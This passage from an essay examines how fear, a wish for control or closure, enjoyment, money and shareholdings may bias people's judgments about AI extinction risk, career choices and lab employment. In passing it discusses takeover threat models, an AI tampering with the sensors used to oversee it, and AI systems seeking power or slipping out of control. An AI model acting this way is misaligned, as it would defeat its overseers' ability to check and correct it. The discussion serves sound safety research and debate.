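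He sets out his own view of fear in a sequence of twelve posts. In the introduction, *Replacing fear*, he warns that his claims rest mostly on his own experience. In *From fear to excitement*, he argues that fear makes it hard to begin a task, creates inner conflict, and steers people badly. The argument about steering matters most for AI risk. If there is only one path, moving away from what you fear takes you towards what you want. But if you can move in many directions, most of the ones that avoid the danger don't lead anywhere you want to go.

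In a simple model of this, the goal lies directly opposite the danger, and a person takes a step in a random direction, ruling out only the directions that lead towards the danger. With one dimension, the whole step is progress towards the goal. Average progress falls to 64% of the step with two dimensions, 26% with ten and 8% with a hundred. A plan to reduce AI risk can vary in many ways, including whom to hire, which models to study and which laws to support.

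The model is unfair to people who are frightened but still think carefully about what to do. Extinction also differs from Ngo's examples, such as years spent on a degree that someone never really wanted. "Anything but loneliness" poorly describes what most people want from a relationship, but "anything but extinction" describes quite well what someone working on existential risk is trying to achieve. They still need to choose a means, which they can't do from fear alone.

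One reader of the post thought that many alignment researchers had been harming their work in this way. Someone who would give up if the problem became too hard has a motive to explain away each new difficulty, and may end up solving an easier, imaginary problem. Other readers defended fear. One blamed the AI race on excitement without enough caution, and someone replied that Google seemed to have dropped its caution for fear of falling behind. Ngo thinks fear is often useful for getting people started. A commenter on another copy of *From fear to excitement* cited a 2019 review by the psychologist Abigail Scholer and colleagues, which covers situations where trying to avoid a bad outcome works at least as well as pursuing a good one.

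Fear of AI could turn some people into campaigners and others into sceptics, depending on whether they think they can help. *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* applies a model by the communication researcher Kim Witte to AI safety. The model predicts that people who see a serious threat will act against it if they believe a response would work. If they doubt that, they will try to control their fear instead, for instance by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated.

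The evidence supports only part of this model. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies with about 27,000 participants and found that frightening messages were moderately persuasive (*d* = 0.29), and more so when they told people what they could do. But the researchers found no circumstances in which such messages backfired. Many of the studies concerned dangers such as smoking, which people can reduce on their own. Nobody can do that with the risk of extinction from AI, so feeling helpless may matter more there.

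In *Sam's Shortform*, Sam describes growing steadily more anxious about extinction for about a year from March 2023. Sam now feels anxious when taking action and depressed when not, but the anxiety is about things like preparing presentations rather than extinction. Action can bring this relief whether or not it reduces the risk. A campaigner who depends on that relief has a motive to overrate the campaign, and to prefer a project that can start immediately to a better one that needs a year of study. The campaign may still be useful. Sam advises anyone in crisis to put getting well ahead of the work.

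### Wanting someone to be in charge

Aaron Kay and colleagues proposed compensatory control theory in 2008. They argued that people find it distressing to think that events are random, so when they feel they lack control over their own lives, they look for reassurance that something else is in control, such as God or the government, or that the world is at least orderly. In one experiment, people who recalled an event they could not control expressed more belief in a God who controls events than people who recalled one they could control. In the same year, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky reported that people who felt a lack of control saw more patterns in random images and were more willing to believe in conspiracies.

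If the theory is right, someone who feels powerless over AI might come to trust that the frontier labs know what they are doing. Someone else might put their faith in a world regulator or a benevolent superintelligence. A third might rather believe that a few ruthless executives are steering the whole industry than that nobody is.

The experiments have not replicated well. In a 2018 study, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, repeated the experiment about God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. Reminding people that they lacked control did not increase their belief in a controlling God. Michiel van Elk and Paul Lodder also found no effect in a series of experiments on illusory patterns.

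The theory's defenders can argue that recalling an unpleasant event for a few minutes is very different from feeling helpless for years. Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who generally felt less control over their lives believed more in a controlling God, but they found no such pattern among Dutch participants. The American correlation fits the theory, but a religious upbringing could also teach people to believe in a controlling God and to feel less control over their own lives. Applying the theory to beliefs about AI is therefore conjecture based on a weakly supported finding.

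### From distrust to steering everything

A person can also come to want control through argument, without feeling powerless. *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, a series of ten essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines how this happens in some thinking about AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Carlsmith presented the argument to a Stanford class on alignment (Carlsmith, 2024) while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and has since moved to Anthropic.

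Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes an outlook that goes further than disbelief in God. A "deep atheist" fundamentally mistrusts both nature and intelligence on its own. Some wasps lay their eggs inside living caterpillars, and the larvae eat their way out, so nature evidently doesn't look after its creatures. A superintelligent machine might be just as indifferent to people, however well it understood them.

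Carlsmith's main example is Yudkowsky, who has written that losing confidence in his Orthodox Jewish parents broke his emotional trust in the sanity of the people around him. Yudkowsky considers such a break necessary for becoming a good reasoner. Carlsmith disagrees, arguing that honest reasoners must accept that reality could be terrible but can still trust their parents, their institutions or natural processes if the evidence supports it. Vigilance also takes time and energy, so it makes sense to check a colleague's arithmetic three times if an error could kill someone, but not if it would only put a wrong number on a slide.

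However, argument alone may not settle how much someone trusts the world. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, argues that formative experiences such as a personal tragedy can change this attitude, often more through emotion and instinct than belief. Two people could then agree about the wasps and still feel very differently about leaving the future to chance. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that trust and distrust are attitudes towards people, so anyone who distrusts nature is treating it as a person.

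The step from distrust to control is clearest in an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, which Carlsmith discusses. Alexander argues that competition rewards whoever gives up other values to gain power. For example, a company that skips its safety tests can release its model first, and its rivals must do the same or fall behind. He thinks competition would slowly destroy everything people care about, so he wants to put a "Gardener" in charge of the entire universe to promote human values. He knows that anyone with that much power might turn out to be a Stalin, and calls the choice between central control and free competition a really hard problem.

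Yudkowsky has proposed something similar on a smaller scale. He thinks humanity's only way out is for someone to use AI to do something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he says he does not advocate this. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to do that could also do a great deal else.

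Distrust of AI can also spread to people. If a slight flaw in the values of a powerful enough AI would ruin the future, a slight flaw in a powerful person's values might ruin it too. Someone who reasons this way could decide that no other human is safe to put in charge and that they can rely only on their own values. People who began by fearing an AI takeover may end up wanting to take over the world first, for their own purposes.

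Carlsmith doesn't advocate trusting everything. He calls the chance that AI systems will seek power in dangerous ways "disturbingly substantial", though he thinks the claim that nearly all of them would do so is among the weaker parts of the case for AI risk. In the last essay, he defends fighting things that are simply bad, such as smallpox and invading Nazi soldiers, often before we fully understand them. He objects to the idea that control is the only alternative to surrender. People already use individual rights, tolerance, and checks and balances to live among others whose values they don't share. He thinks these traditions should guide how people treat AI systems and each other, but won't ensure a good future by themselves.

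Carlsmith also warns against letting a philosophical mood replace predictions about what AI systems will do. Someone with no interest in philosophy can look at the technical evidence and conclude that AI may kill everyone. If that conclusion is right, the danger is enough to explain a wish to control AI.

The same caution applies to Ngo's claim, in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He means that its members tend to do things that increase its power, such as raising large sums of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and trying to shape the values of AI systems. He does not say that they are selfish, or even wrong to do this. But people who wanted power for themselves would often do the same things, so outsiders can't easily infer motives from these actions. A more informative test would be whether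 an organisation supports a rule that would make the world safer but reduce the organisation's own influence.

### Feeling in control already

Developers may have the opposite problem and overestimate their control. In 1975, the psychologist Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When later asked to sell it back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others, although choosing did not improve their odds. Langer called this an "illusion of control".

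The AI researcher Andrew Critch included the illusion of control in a list of biases likely to make people misjudge AI risk. He drafted the list in 2018 for a long research agenda on existential safety, and chose biases that he thought had survived psychology's replication problems. For the illusion of control, he cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments. He removed the list because a prospective co-author feared that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science to follow it. The co-author then decided not to be named on the agenda anyway, and Critch published the list separately some years later.

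Critch worries that developers might deploy an AI system without realising that humanity can't stop it from transforming the world. There is no established science yet for recognising such a system, so they would have to rely on intuition. A team that has shut down and retrained a hundred earlier models may naturally expect to be able to do the same with the next one. Critch adds that a team that misunderstands its system this badly has probably misjudged the system's goals as well. A reader questioned this, since mistakes about a system's abilities and mistakes about its goals could be independent. Critch expects them together because they could both come from a poor understanding of how the system works.

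Several of the other biases on his list would also make developers too confident. People tend to persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, and Critch cites evidence that software teams are prone to this. People also grow to like what they see often, which could make a team fond of a dangerous model. "Optimism bias", the belief that misfortunes are more likely to happen to others, fits less well because extinction would happen to everyone, but it could still lead a team to think its own system is safer than its competitors'.

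In 2011, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore reported that people overestimate their control when they have little, but underestimate it when they have a lot. This suggests that people are bad at judging how much control they have, and that their errors need not come from a wish to feel powerful. The finding still supports Critch's fear about systems that nobody can control, because developers would have little control and would tend to overestimate it. But if AI systems are easy to control, the same error would make people too pessimistic about controlling them.

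People who campaign against AI development can have the illusion of control too. On the End of World Beliefs Scale, a person can score high both on how near the end feels and on how much control they feel over it. Someone may be right that disaster is close but badly wrong that their own petition could prevent it.

### Wanting an answer

Not knowing is uncomfortable even for people who don't want to be in charge. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster describe two effects of the need for closure, the wish for any firm answer. People "seize" on an answer quickly and then "freeze", holding on to it so that the question stays closed. Time pressure, noise and tiredness can increase the need, and some people have more of it than others.

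A high need for closure can make people stubborn or easy to persuade, depending on how much they already know. In mock-jury experiments that Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem published in 1993, people with a high need for closure resisted their partner's arguments if they already had enough information to form a view. If they had too little, they accepted those arguments more readily than people with a low need. In AI risk, a newcomer under pressure to choose a career might adopt the first confident opinion they hear, while a veteran under similar pressure might refuse to reconsider an old one.

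Unlike a shared hope or fear, the need for closure could also widen disagreement within a group without changing its average estimate. Suppose 100 researchers have seen evidence that justifies a p(doom) of 30%, and another 100 have seen evidence that justifies 70%. If they all find that uncertainty hard to tolerate and settle on the nearest answer that feels certain, the first group might say 5% and the second 95%. The average would stay at 50%, but the gap between the groups would grow from 40 percentage points to 90.

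AI researchers as a whole don't show this pattern. Half of the answers in the latest AI Impacts survey lay between 1% and 25%, which leaves the question open. Those who gave more extreme answers may have had good reasons, and the survey didn't measure need for closure. Even a middling number could give closure to someone who has repeated "10%" for years and no longer thinks about where it came from.

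People who do want the question closed can close it in at least three ways.

Someone who is sure of catastrophe no longer has to watch each new model for signs of hope or wonder whether a different job would do more good. One reader of Valentine's post said that thinking about doom was fun and made them more motivated and self-confident, since nothing worse could happen if the world was ending. The reader didn't say that this enjoyment was why they believed in doom.

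A safety researcher gave a fuller account in another online discussion. At 21, after reading an essay by Yudkowsky, they spent nearly a year burned out and weeping at night. At 24 they are much calmer, and they now expect either death or a world in which everyone has the resources of a trillionaire. This leaves out many futures in between, such as one in which a small group uses AI to keep everyone else poor. The researcher gives reasons for dismissing these, including that nobody would need human slaves if machines could do the work better. They credit their calm to the thought that people's lives have meaning even if civilisation ends, not to this simpler picture of the future.

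Carlsmith doesn't believe that AI is safe, but he describes the relief that this belief could offer. When he talks with people who aren't worried about AI and starts to see the world as they do, he sometimes feels himself let go of a tension he hadn't noticed. He doesn't think of himself as someone whom AI risk affects much from day to day, so for someone more anxious, the relief could be a strong incentive to believe that AI is safe. But the people he was talking to may never have felt that tension, and they may have reached their view by weighing the evidence.

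**The hope that a superintelligence will settle everything.** As a teenager, Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligence would discover the meaning of life so that humans wouldn't have to. Alexander's Gardener, also a superintelligence, would settle who wins the competition for power. Both men were open about what they wanted, but neither said he wanted it in order to escape uncertainty, and readers can assess Alexander's argument about competition on its own terms.

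Handing the question to a superintelligence doesn't remove the uncertainty, because before switching it on, its builders would have to be confident, without its help, that it had the right values. Someone who longs for the matter to be over is badly placed to judge whether they have done enough checking.

The same longing could affect which policies people support. A permanent ban on superintelligence, a race to build a friendly one and a single decisive act like Yudkowsky's all offer an end to the problem. A two-year pause, after which governments must decide whether to renew it, offers only more years of argument, even if it would let them learn something before making a choice they can't undo. No experiment has shown that people with a high need for closure favour the more final plans for AI, but this would be simple to test because short questionnaires already measure that need.

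Such a study could also ask people how they feel about good news. Evidence that lowers their p(doom) from 95% to 60% should please anyone who wants humanity to survive, but someone who has found peace in being certain might find 60% harder to live with, because they would have to start hoping again.

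## How motives steer the choice of projects and employers

A researcher can judge existential risk from AI correctly and still spend ten years on the wrong project. To choose a project, she has to guess how likely it is to succeed and how much it would help, and these guesses are as hard to check as a p(doom). Suppose one project has a 2% chance of working and would cut the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, for an average benefit of 0.1 points. Another has a 50% chance of working and would cut it by 0.05 points, for an average benefit of 0.025 points. The first project is four times as good. But if she would rather do the second, she only has to halve her guess about the first project's chances and double her guess about the second project's benefit for the two to look equal, and she can do this without changing her p(doom).

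### Searching under the streetlight

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues that most people in AI safety work on problems that are easy to make progress on, and that these are mostly not the problems that will decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

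Part of his explanation involves no bias. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge it. He gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

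To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one, and funders renew only those who have results after a year. If 5% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, two or three people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. The hard problem's share of the field falls from half to about 6%, even if everyone judged the evidence fairly. Wentworth accepts that under this model the easy problems could still be the right ones.

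He thinks a motive explains the rest. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, is also studying latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start, and her attention slides back to something easier. This is close to Herd's account of how people avoid unpleasant conclusions, except that Carol is avoiding the feeling of being stuck. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard part later. Most often, according to Wentworth, people like Carol don't ask whether the easier work helps, because their friends treat it as useful.

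Wentworth tells a similar story about the head of an imaginary AI lab, who wants to win the race to build advanced AI but also needs a safety strategy. One respected thinker's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety, while another's can, at a stretch, be read as allowing it. The lab adopts the second theory and then softens it further. Wentworth leaves open whether the executive wants political cover or is sincerely worried and bad at noticing his own rationalisations.

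Nate Soares had made a related complaint in 2022, though he said less about psychology. He fears what he calls the "sharp left turn", when an AI system's abilities start to work in many new areas but its alignment fails to carry over. He went through more than a dozen research directions and asked whether each would help with that problem if it succeeded. He thought four or five might. At least nine seemed to him to either assume the problem away or hope that people could avoid facing it. He forecast "death by problem not assailed" rather than death by a problem too hard to solve.

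Soares added several caveats. He wrote most of the post as dialogues with imaginary versions of real researchers, admitted that he had probably misunderstood some of them, and had shown only a few of the dialogues to the researchers depicted. He called everyone on the list praiseworthy and said that he had tried to solve the hard problem himself for a few years and failed. He also noted that MIRI, where he works, funds or offers to fund almost everyone whose work he rates highly by this standard. This overlap would arise if MIRI funds good work, but also if his taste and MIRI's have the same flaws.

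### Is it a flinch or a reasonable choice?

Wentworth predicts that someone argued out of one rationalisation will promptly find another. This makes his claim about the flinch as hard to disprove as Valentine's theory of fear, since any defence of the work can count as another rationalisation. Wentworth also assumes, without arguing for it, that the work is misdirected, and refers readers who disagree to other posts.

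One critic replied that if Wentworth were right, he should be able to convince other researchers that their projects were doomed, and doubted that he could. Someone who has had many of these conversations answered that people rarely insist that their work will solve alignment, only that it is valuable. When shown that it can't solve the problem, they say it may be part of a larger solution or a step towards something better. This claim is more specific than the original, but an honest researcher would say the same thing if it were true, and most useful research in any field is only part of a larger solution.

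Another way to test for the flinch would be to pay people for a careful account of why a hard problem defeated them. If funders are the main cause, this should keep more people working on hard problems. If flinching is the main cause, it should make little difference, because Carol turned away within seconds, not when her grant ran out. Nobody seems to have tried this. The nearest thing to an experiment in Wentworth's post is a secondhand report of a workshop where people tried to plan full solutions to levels of a puzzle game before making a move. Participants apparently kept adding an assumption that made the level easier and saying it was impossible otherwise. That suggests the habit is real, but the participants had no careers at stake in the game, so it may come from frustration more than from self-interest.

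Others defended the easier work. A researcher who helped write a proposal to make AI systems truthful, which Soares had criticised, replied that it had never aimed at the hard part of alignment. He said he didn't see the hard part clearly and feared that tackling it too early would miss the point. He preferred to build up knowledge around it and check from time to time whether it had become clearer. He accepted that Soares might fairly blame him for choosing other work, but not for failing to notice the problem. He also agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the hard part, and suggested that many of them spend at least a little time trying to understand it.

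His reply is an example of a reasonable choice of easier work, because he can say what he is leaving out, why, and what would persuade him to change. Carol, in Wentworth's story, can't do this because she stopped thinking before she had a view.

Easier work can also reduce the risk without addressing the hardest problem. Soares himself strongly supports interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside AI systems, although he doubts it will go far enough. When Wentworth praised one conference but dismissed the rest of the field, a researcher who had helped organise the conference objected to the dismissal. The researcher pointed out that alarming demonstrations of model behaviour are not deep science but have probably done more to influence policy.

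The disagreement depends heavily on how much time is left. One person who broadly agrees with Wentworth thinks the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve alignment by accumulating easy results, but would take far too long. But a short deadline doesn't clearly favour working on the hard problems either. Soares guessed that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, the theoretical work he most admired would take a century to produce the understanding alignment needs. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, neither approach is likely to finish in time, and a modest safety technique that works on existing models may be more useful than the first 5% of a theory.

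### Work that people enjoy

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety and effective altruism, says that many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and that they often conclude machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. A long pause in AI development would stop them doing work they like, so he wonders whether those who oppose one do so on ethical grounds or because it would interfere with their careers.

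His observation fits an innocent explanation equally well. People tend to enjoy what they are good at, and that is usually where they should contribute. An engineer who says "I can help most by testing models" may be right. She should be more suspicious of herself if she also thinks the field most needs model testing, because that depends on the problem, not on her skills. If machine learning researchers, lawyers and philosophers each conclude that the field most needs more people with their own training, at most one group is right.

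A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied to Dickens that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find it in plenty of other places. He described colleagues who complain when their team's strategy drifts away from existential risk and who give up credit for work they think matters. He accepted that the conflicts of interest were real, but said he would be shocked if even half of the safety researchers he had in mind were not strongly motivated by reducing the risk. His account is good evidence that these researchers care about reducing the risk, but weaker evidence that they have chosen the best way to do it, because someone who sincerely wants to prevent extinction can still overrate the most enjoyable approach.

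Dickens warns readers that they might not be able to trust him either. He puts the chance of catastrophe at two in three if AI companies follow their current plans for aligning superintelligence, and says this pessimism may bias his view of some strategies.

### Why slowing AI down went unexamined

Enjoyment and friendship may also have kept people from considering slowing AI development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who leads AI Impacts, describes years of conversations in which people who feared extinction from AI dismissed the idea almost as soon as it came up. Grace was not certain that slowing down was right, but she objected that people held it to a different standard. They would spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence because the stakes were so high, yet regard trying to persuade companies and governments to wait as hopelessly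 ambitious.

Grace found that people had a "can't do attitude" towards slowing AI that they did not have towards technical research. She compares this to inviting a friend to the beach. A friend who wants to go will manage without a towel or a car, while one who doesn't will raise a new problem each time you solve the last, first a parcel that might arrive, then the wind, then dinner.

People gave her respectable arguments, for example that careful developers would slow down and lose to reckless ones. But she also suspected motives that they would be less keen to defend:

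- They might die just before AI made very long lives possible.
- They admired technology and hated to look like Luddites.
- They found the project of building a mind fascinating.
- They disliked conflict, especially with friends who worked on making AI more capable.
- The phrase "slow down AI" made them think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the subject.

Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, has written openly that he "selfishly" wants AI to develop fast enough to benefit himself, his friends and his family, and that he will accept some added risk for it. He also put the chance that AI ends up bad for humans at 15% and said it was not his place to make such a decision for everyone. His defenders replied that a person can care about both existential risk and living relatives.

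Even a purely selfish wish to live longer is not always a reason to favour faster AI development. A 40-year-old American has roughly a 3% chance of dying in the next ten years. If that person cared only about their own survival, they should welcome a ten-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 3 percentage points. At 75 the chance of dying is nearer 40%, and few delays would be worth it. Someone in their thirties who opposes any slowdown because they want to live longer has probably not made this calculation, although they may be thinking of their parents, as Sevilla was.

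Grace also examined the argument about losing a race, using deliberately simple games. Two sides each own things worth 10 units, and building advanced AI costs 1 unit. If either side builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything. If they survive and only one side has built it, that side takes everything the other owns. Your side's average results are as follows.

| | The other side builds | The other side doesn't |
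|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You don't build | −10 | 0 |

Each side should build if the other will and hold back if the other will hold back, so both sides benefit from an agreement. With the same payoffs, each side should build whatever the other does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and hold back whatever the other does if it is above 90%. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to about 8%. Grace says she made up her payoffs. But people who rejected a slowdown because "we would lose the race" were also relying on some set of numbers, and she found that most had not checked what those numbers were.

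Her account of their motives is less certain. She calls it an impression from her own part of a large community, and she says one of her diagnoses may be unfair. People may also have thought a slowdown was hopeless because few politicians or voters took any interest in advanced AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

Slowing AI became a much more common goal soon after Grace's post. In 2026, Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that 1,386 people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, as Zvi Mowshowitz records in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Researchers' hopes for long lives and their love of technology are unlikely to have faded in the four years after the post, so these were probably not the main obstacle to supporting a slowdown. A belief that slowing down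 was impossible, or a taboo on discussing it, could change much faster. *What just happened?* argues that a taboo of this kind went beyond the question of speed, and that the community was unwilling until recently to criticise AI companies or challenge powerful people directly.

### A sceptic joins a frontier lab

Money, status, and the company of colleagues who believe in the work can all influence a person's choice of employer. Joe Carlsmith gave an unusually full account of his own choice in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic, helping to design the character of its model Claude and the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave.

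In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith writes that he thought joining Anthropic might be the best way for him to help the world through the transition to advanced AI, though he wasn't confident. The work suited a philosopher, it could matter more as models became more capable, and he wanted to see firsthand what he had been writing about from a distance. One argument he gave against the job was that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case writing better instructions would do little good. He gave this some weight but listed several reasons to try anyway, including that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were flawed.

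He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, though a lower estimate would have made his move easier to defend. He also said that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that outcome. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that even a purely selfish person would probably gain from a delay of a few years. If a motive distorted his decision, it must have done so through other judgments, such as whether Anthropic does more good than harm and whether he could do more good elsewhere. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, mainly because it can set standards for the industry, share alignment research and support regulation. But he admits that he is less sure than he would like to be, and he warns against counting on the company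 to do these things when they would seriously hurt its business.

Carlsmith then went through the ways in which the job could affect his judgment or his honesty.

| Risk | What he did or planned |
|---|---|
| The company might restrict what he says in public | Agreed beforehand that he needs approval only for writing about his own work there, and can otherwise write freely if he speaks only for himself |
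| Colleagues might gradually change his views | Had already published his main views, and plans to keep talking to people who disagree |
| Salary and shares might make him reluctant to harm the business | Plans to live so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value |
| His presence might suggest that he endorses the company | Published his disagreements with it |

He said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. On the second risk, he declined to promise that he would never move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. That is reasonable, but if his views did change, neither he nor his readers could easily tell whether he had learned something or just drifted toward the opinions around him.

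### The argument over shares

A reader named Adam objected to the shares. Carlsmith would be helping to judge whether a model's character was safe, and Adam thought people in such jobs should make sure they would not lose huge sums if they concluded that training or deployment should stop.

Another Anthropic employee, who had legally pledged half of their shares to charity, defended holding shares. They said they could hardly remember thinking about the shares' value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought people's views were influenced far more by friends, colleagues and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

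The claim about friends and colleagues may well be true, but it doesn't justify the shares. As another reader pointed out, if two things bias a person in the same direction, removing the smaller one still helps. The employee's record also comes from ordinary decisions with little money at stake. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. That decision could wipe out much of the value of everyone's shares, and years of unbiased behaviour over small sums would not show how people would reason about it.

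Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He thought the money could distort his beliefs about what is safe, and that even if his beliefs were accurate, it could give him a reason to act against the world's interests. He still decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question under review. He wanted to be able to donate the money, but he also mentioned security, freedom to choose his next job, helping his family and perhaps having children, and said that not all of these reasons were altruistic. He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone, because if only safety staff gave up their shares, they would earn far less than colleagues who make models more powerful, and some good researchers would switch to that work.

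This openness makes his reasoning easier to assess than most people's. But by the time he reviews the decision, he will have spent months or years holding shares and working with colleagues who also hold them, so any bias this causes will also affect the review.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, made the bluntest criticism. She called Carlsmith a "sellout" and his explanation "grade A cope", comments she reproduces in *Read “The moral critic of the AI industry”*. She later told the podcaster Liron Shapira, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic."

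Elmore calls Carlsmith's explanation "cope", meaning that he wrote it to make himself feel better about a decision he had made for other reasons. She offers no evidence for this in these comments, and the length and anguish of the post would fit either a rationalisation or an honest struggle. She also claims that nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic. That claim concerns the work's effects on the world, so people can argue about it without guessing at motives. Carlsmith had already answered it by arguing that the world needs safer AI systems as well as restraint, and that people inside companies can promote restraint too.

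Harsh words may still have an effect. Mordechai Rorvig, who interviewed Elmore, had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and began to wonder whether that had been too forgiving. Grace lists stigma among the ways to slow AI down, and stigma can deter people from joining a lab even when it is unfair to its target. A reader of Elmore's post asked why Carlsmith, who supports efforts to stop any company from imposing this kind of risk, had not signed a public statement calling for limits on superintelligence. The reader had asked Carlsmith directly and complained of getting no answer.

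### A conflict that disclosure can't remove

Carlsmith could have refused the shares, but Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, had a conflict of interest that was harder to give up, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In 2024 he announced in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for a research post. He was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about that, especially given his marriage.

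One reader found Karnofsky's new job more worrying because it might let him influence national policy, and guessed that he was among the ten people in the world who would lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not currently plan to sell all her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried voting rights that affected how the company was run, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about his wife's company even if she owned none of it. He said the conflict "isn't going away" and readers would have to decide how much to discount his arguments. He also said that he had publicly stated the world would pause AI if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares.

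The last point is better evidence than a statement of good intentions, because people can check his recommendations against the company's commercial interests. It isn't conclusive, since a policy can cost a company money and still be milder than what someone without a conflict of interest would propose.

His disclosure also became less useful to outsiders once he changed jobs. At the Carnegie Endowment he controlled little except his own time and arguments, and a sceptical reader could check the arguments. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on safety strategy, an appointment the company had not announced when *Fortune* reported it (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Advice given inside a company can shape its decisions without outsiders seeing it, so they can't discount it for bias as they would a published essay.

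Employees without shares or family ties still have salaries to lose. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Whichever account is right, colleagues who believe Balesni have reason to think they could lose their own jobs for dissenting.

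### Would I still choose it?

A researcher could ask herself whether she would still choose her project if it were dull, unpaid or unpopular. Asking about each separately helps, because she might be willing to give up the salary but not her friends' admiration.

If her answer is no, the project may still be a good one. People need an income, they do better work when they enjoy it, and a project's popularity is some evidence that informed people think well of it. She learns only that pay, enjoyment or approval affects her choice, and so where she is most likely to overestimate the project's value.

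People who say they would still choose a project if it were unpaid and unpopular may be wrong, because working for free is easy to imagine and people often mispredict what they would do. The question also fails to detect some motives. A person who enjoys being the lone dissenter will happily choose an unpopular project, and one who finds meaning in sacrifice may prefer an unpaid one. A better question for them is whether they would still want the work if it were fashionable and well paid.

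A better version of the question is about her beliefs instead of her behaviour. Would she still recommend the project to an equally skilled stranger if it paid half as much? The stranger might reasonably turn it down, but halving the salary doesn't change how much the work would reduce the risk. If the project seems less important to her when she imagines the lower salary, the money has been affecting her judgment of its importance as well as her willingness to do it.

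Someone who passes this version can admit to ordinary motives without much harm. An engineer might know that she would give up in despair after six months on the hardest problem in alignment but could work for ten years on a more pleasant one. She may do more good by choosing the pleasant one, as long as she doesn't tell newcomers and funders that it is what the field needs most.

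## How to tell a motivated belief from an honest disagreement

A researcher can ask herself whether she would still recommend her project at half the salary, but she can't easily ask an opponent that question. People arguing about existential risk from AI often just assume that a sceptic is protecting his shares or that a campaigner needs a cause. Even when such an accusation is correct, it is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems, and it is hard to tell whether it is correct by watching how the accused person reasons.

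### The debunking argument, premise by premise

A debunking argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A motive caused the person's belief.
2. The motive would have led to that belief whether or not it was true.
3. Therefore, the fact that the person holds the belief is no evidence for it, and anyone who relied on that fact should become less confident.

Showing that someone has a motive doesn't establish the first premise. An engineer might start studying whether AI models hide their abilities because she wants a promotion. Her ambition would explain why she took up the question, but not necessarily why she reached her answer.

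The second premise needs care because many causes of belief have nothing to do with truth. Someone may know machine learning only because a particular university admitted them. In *The Puzzle of Motivated Reasoning*, Yim (2023) distinguishes causes that at least give a person concepts for handling information from causes that supply no standard of judgment. An education would be the first kind. Yim suggests that desires and hallucinations are the second kind, though he treats the desire to know the truth separately.

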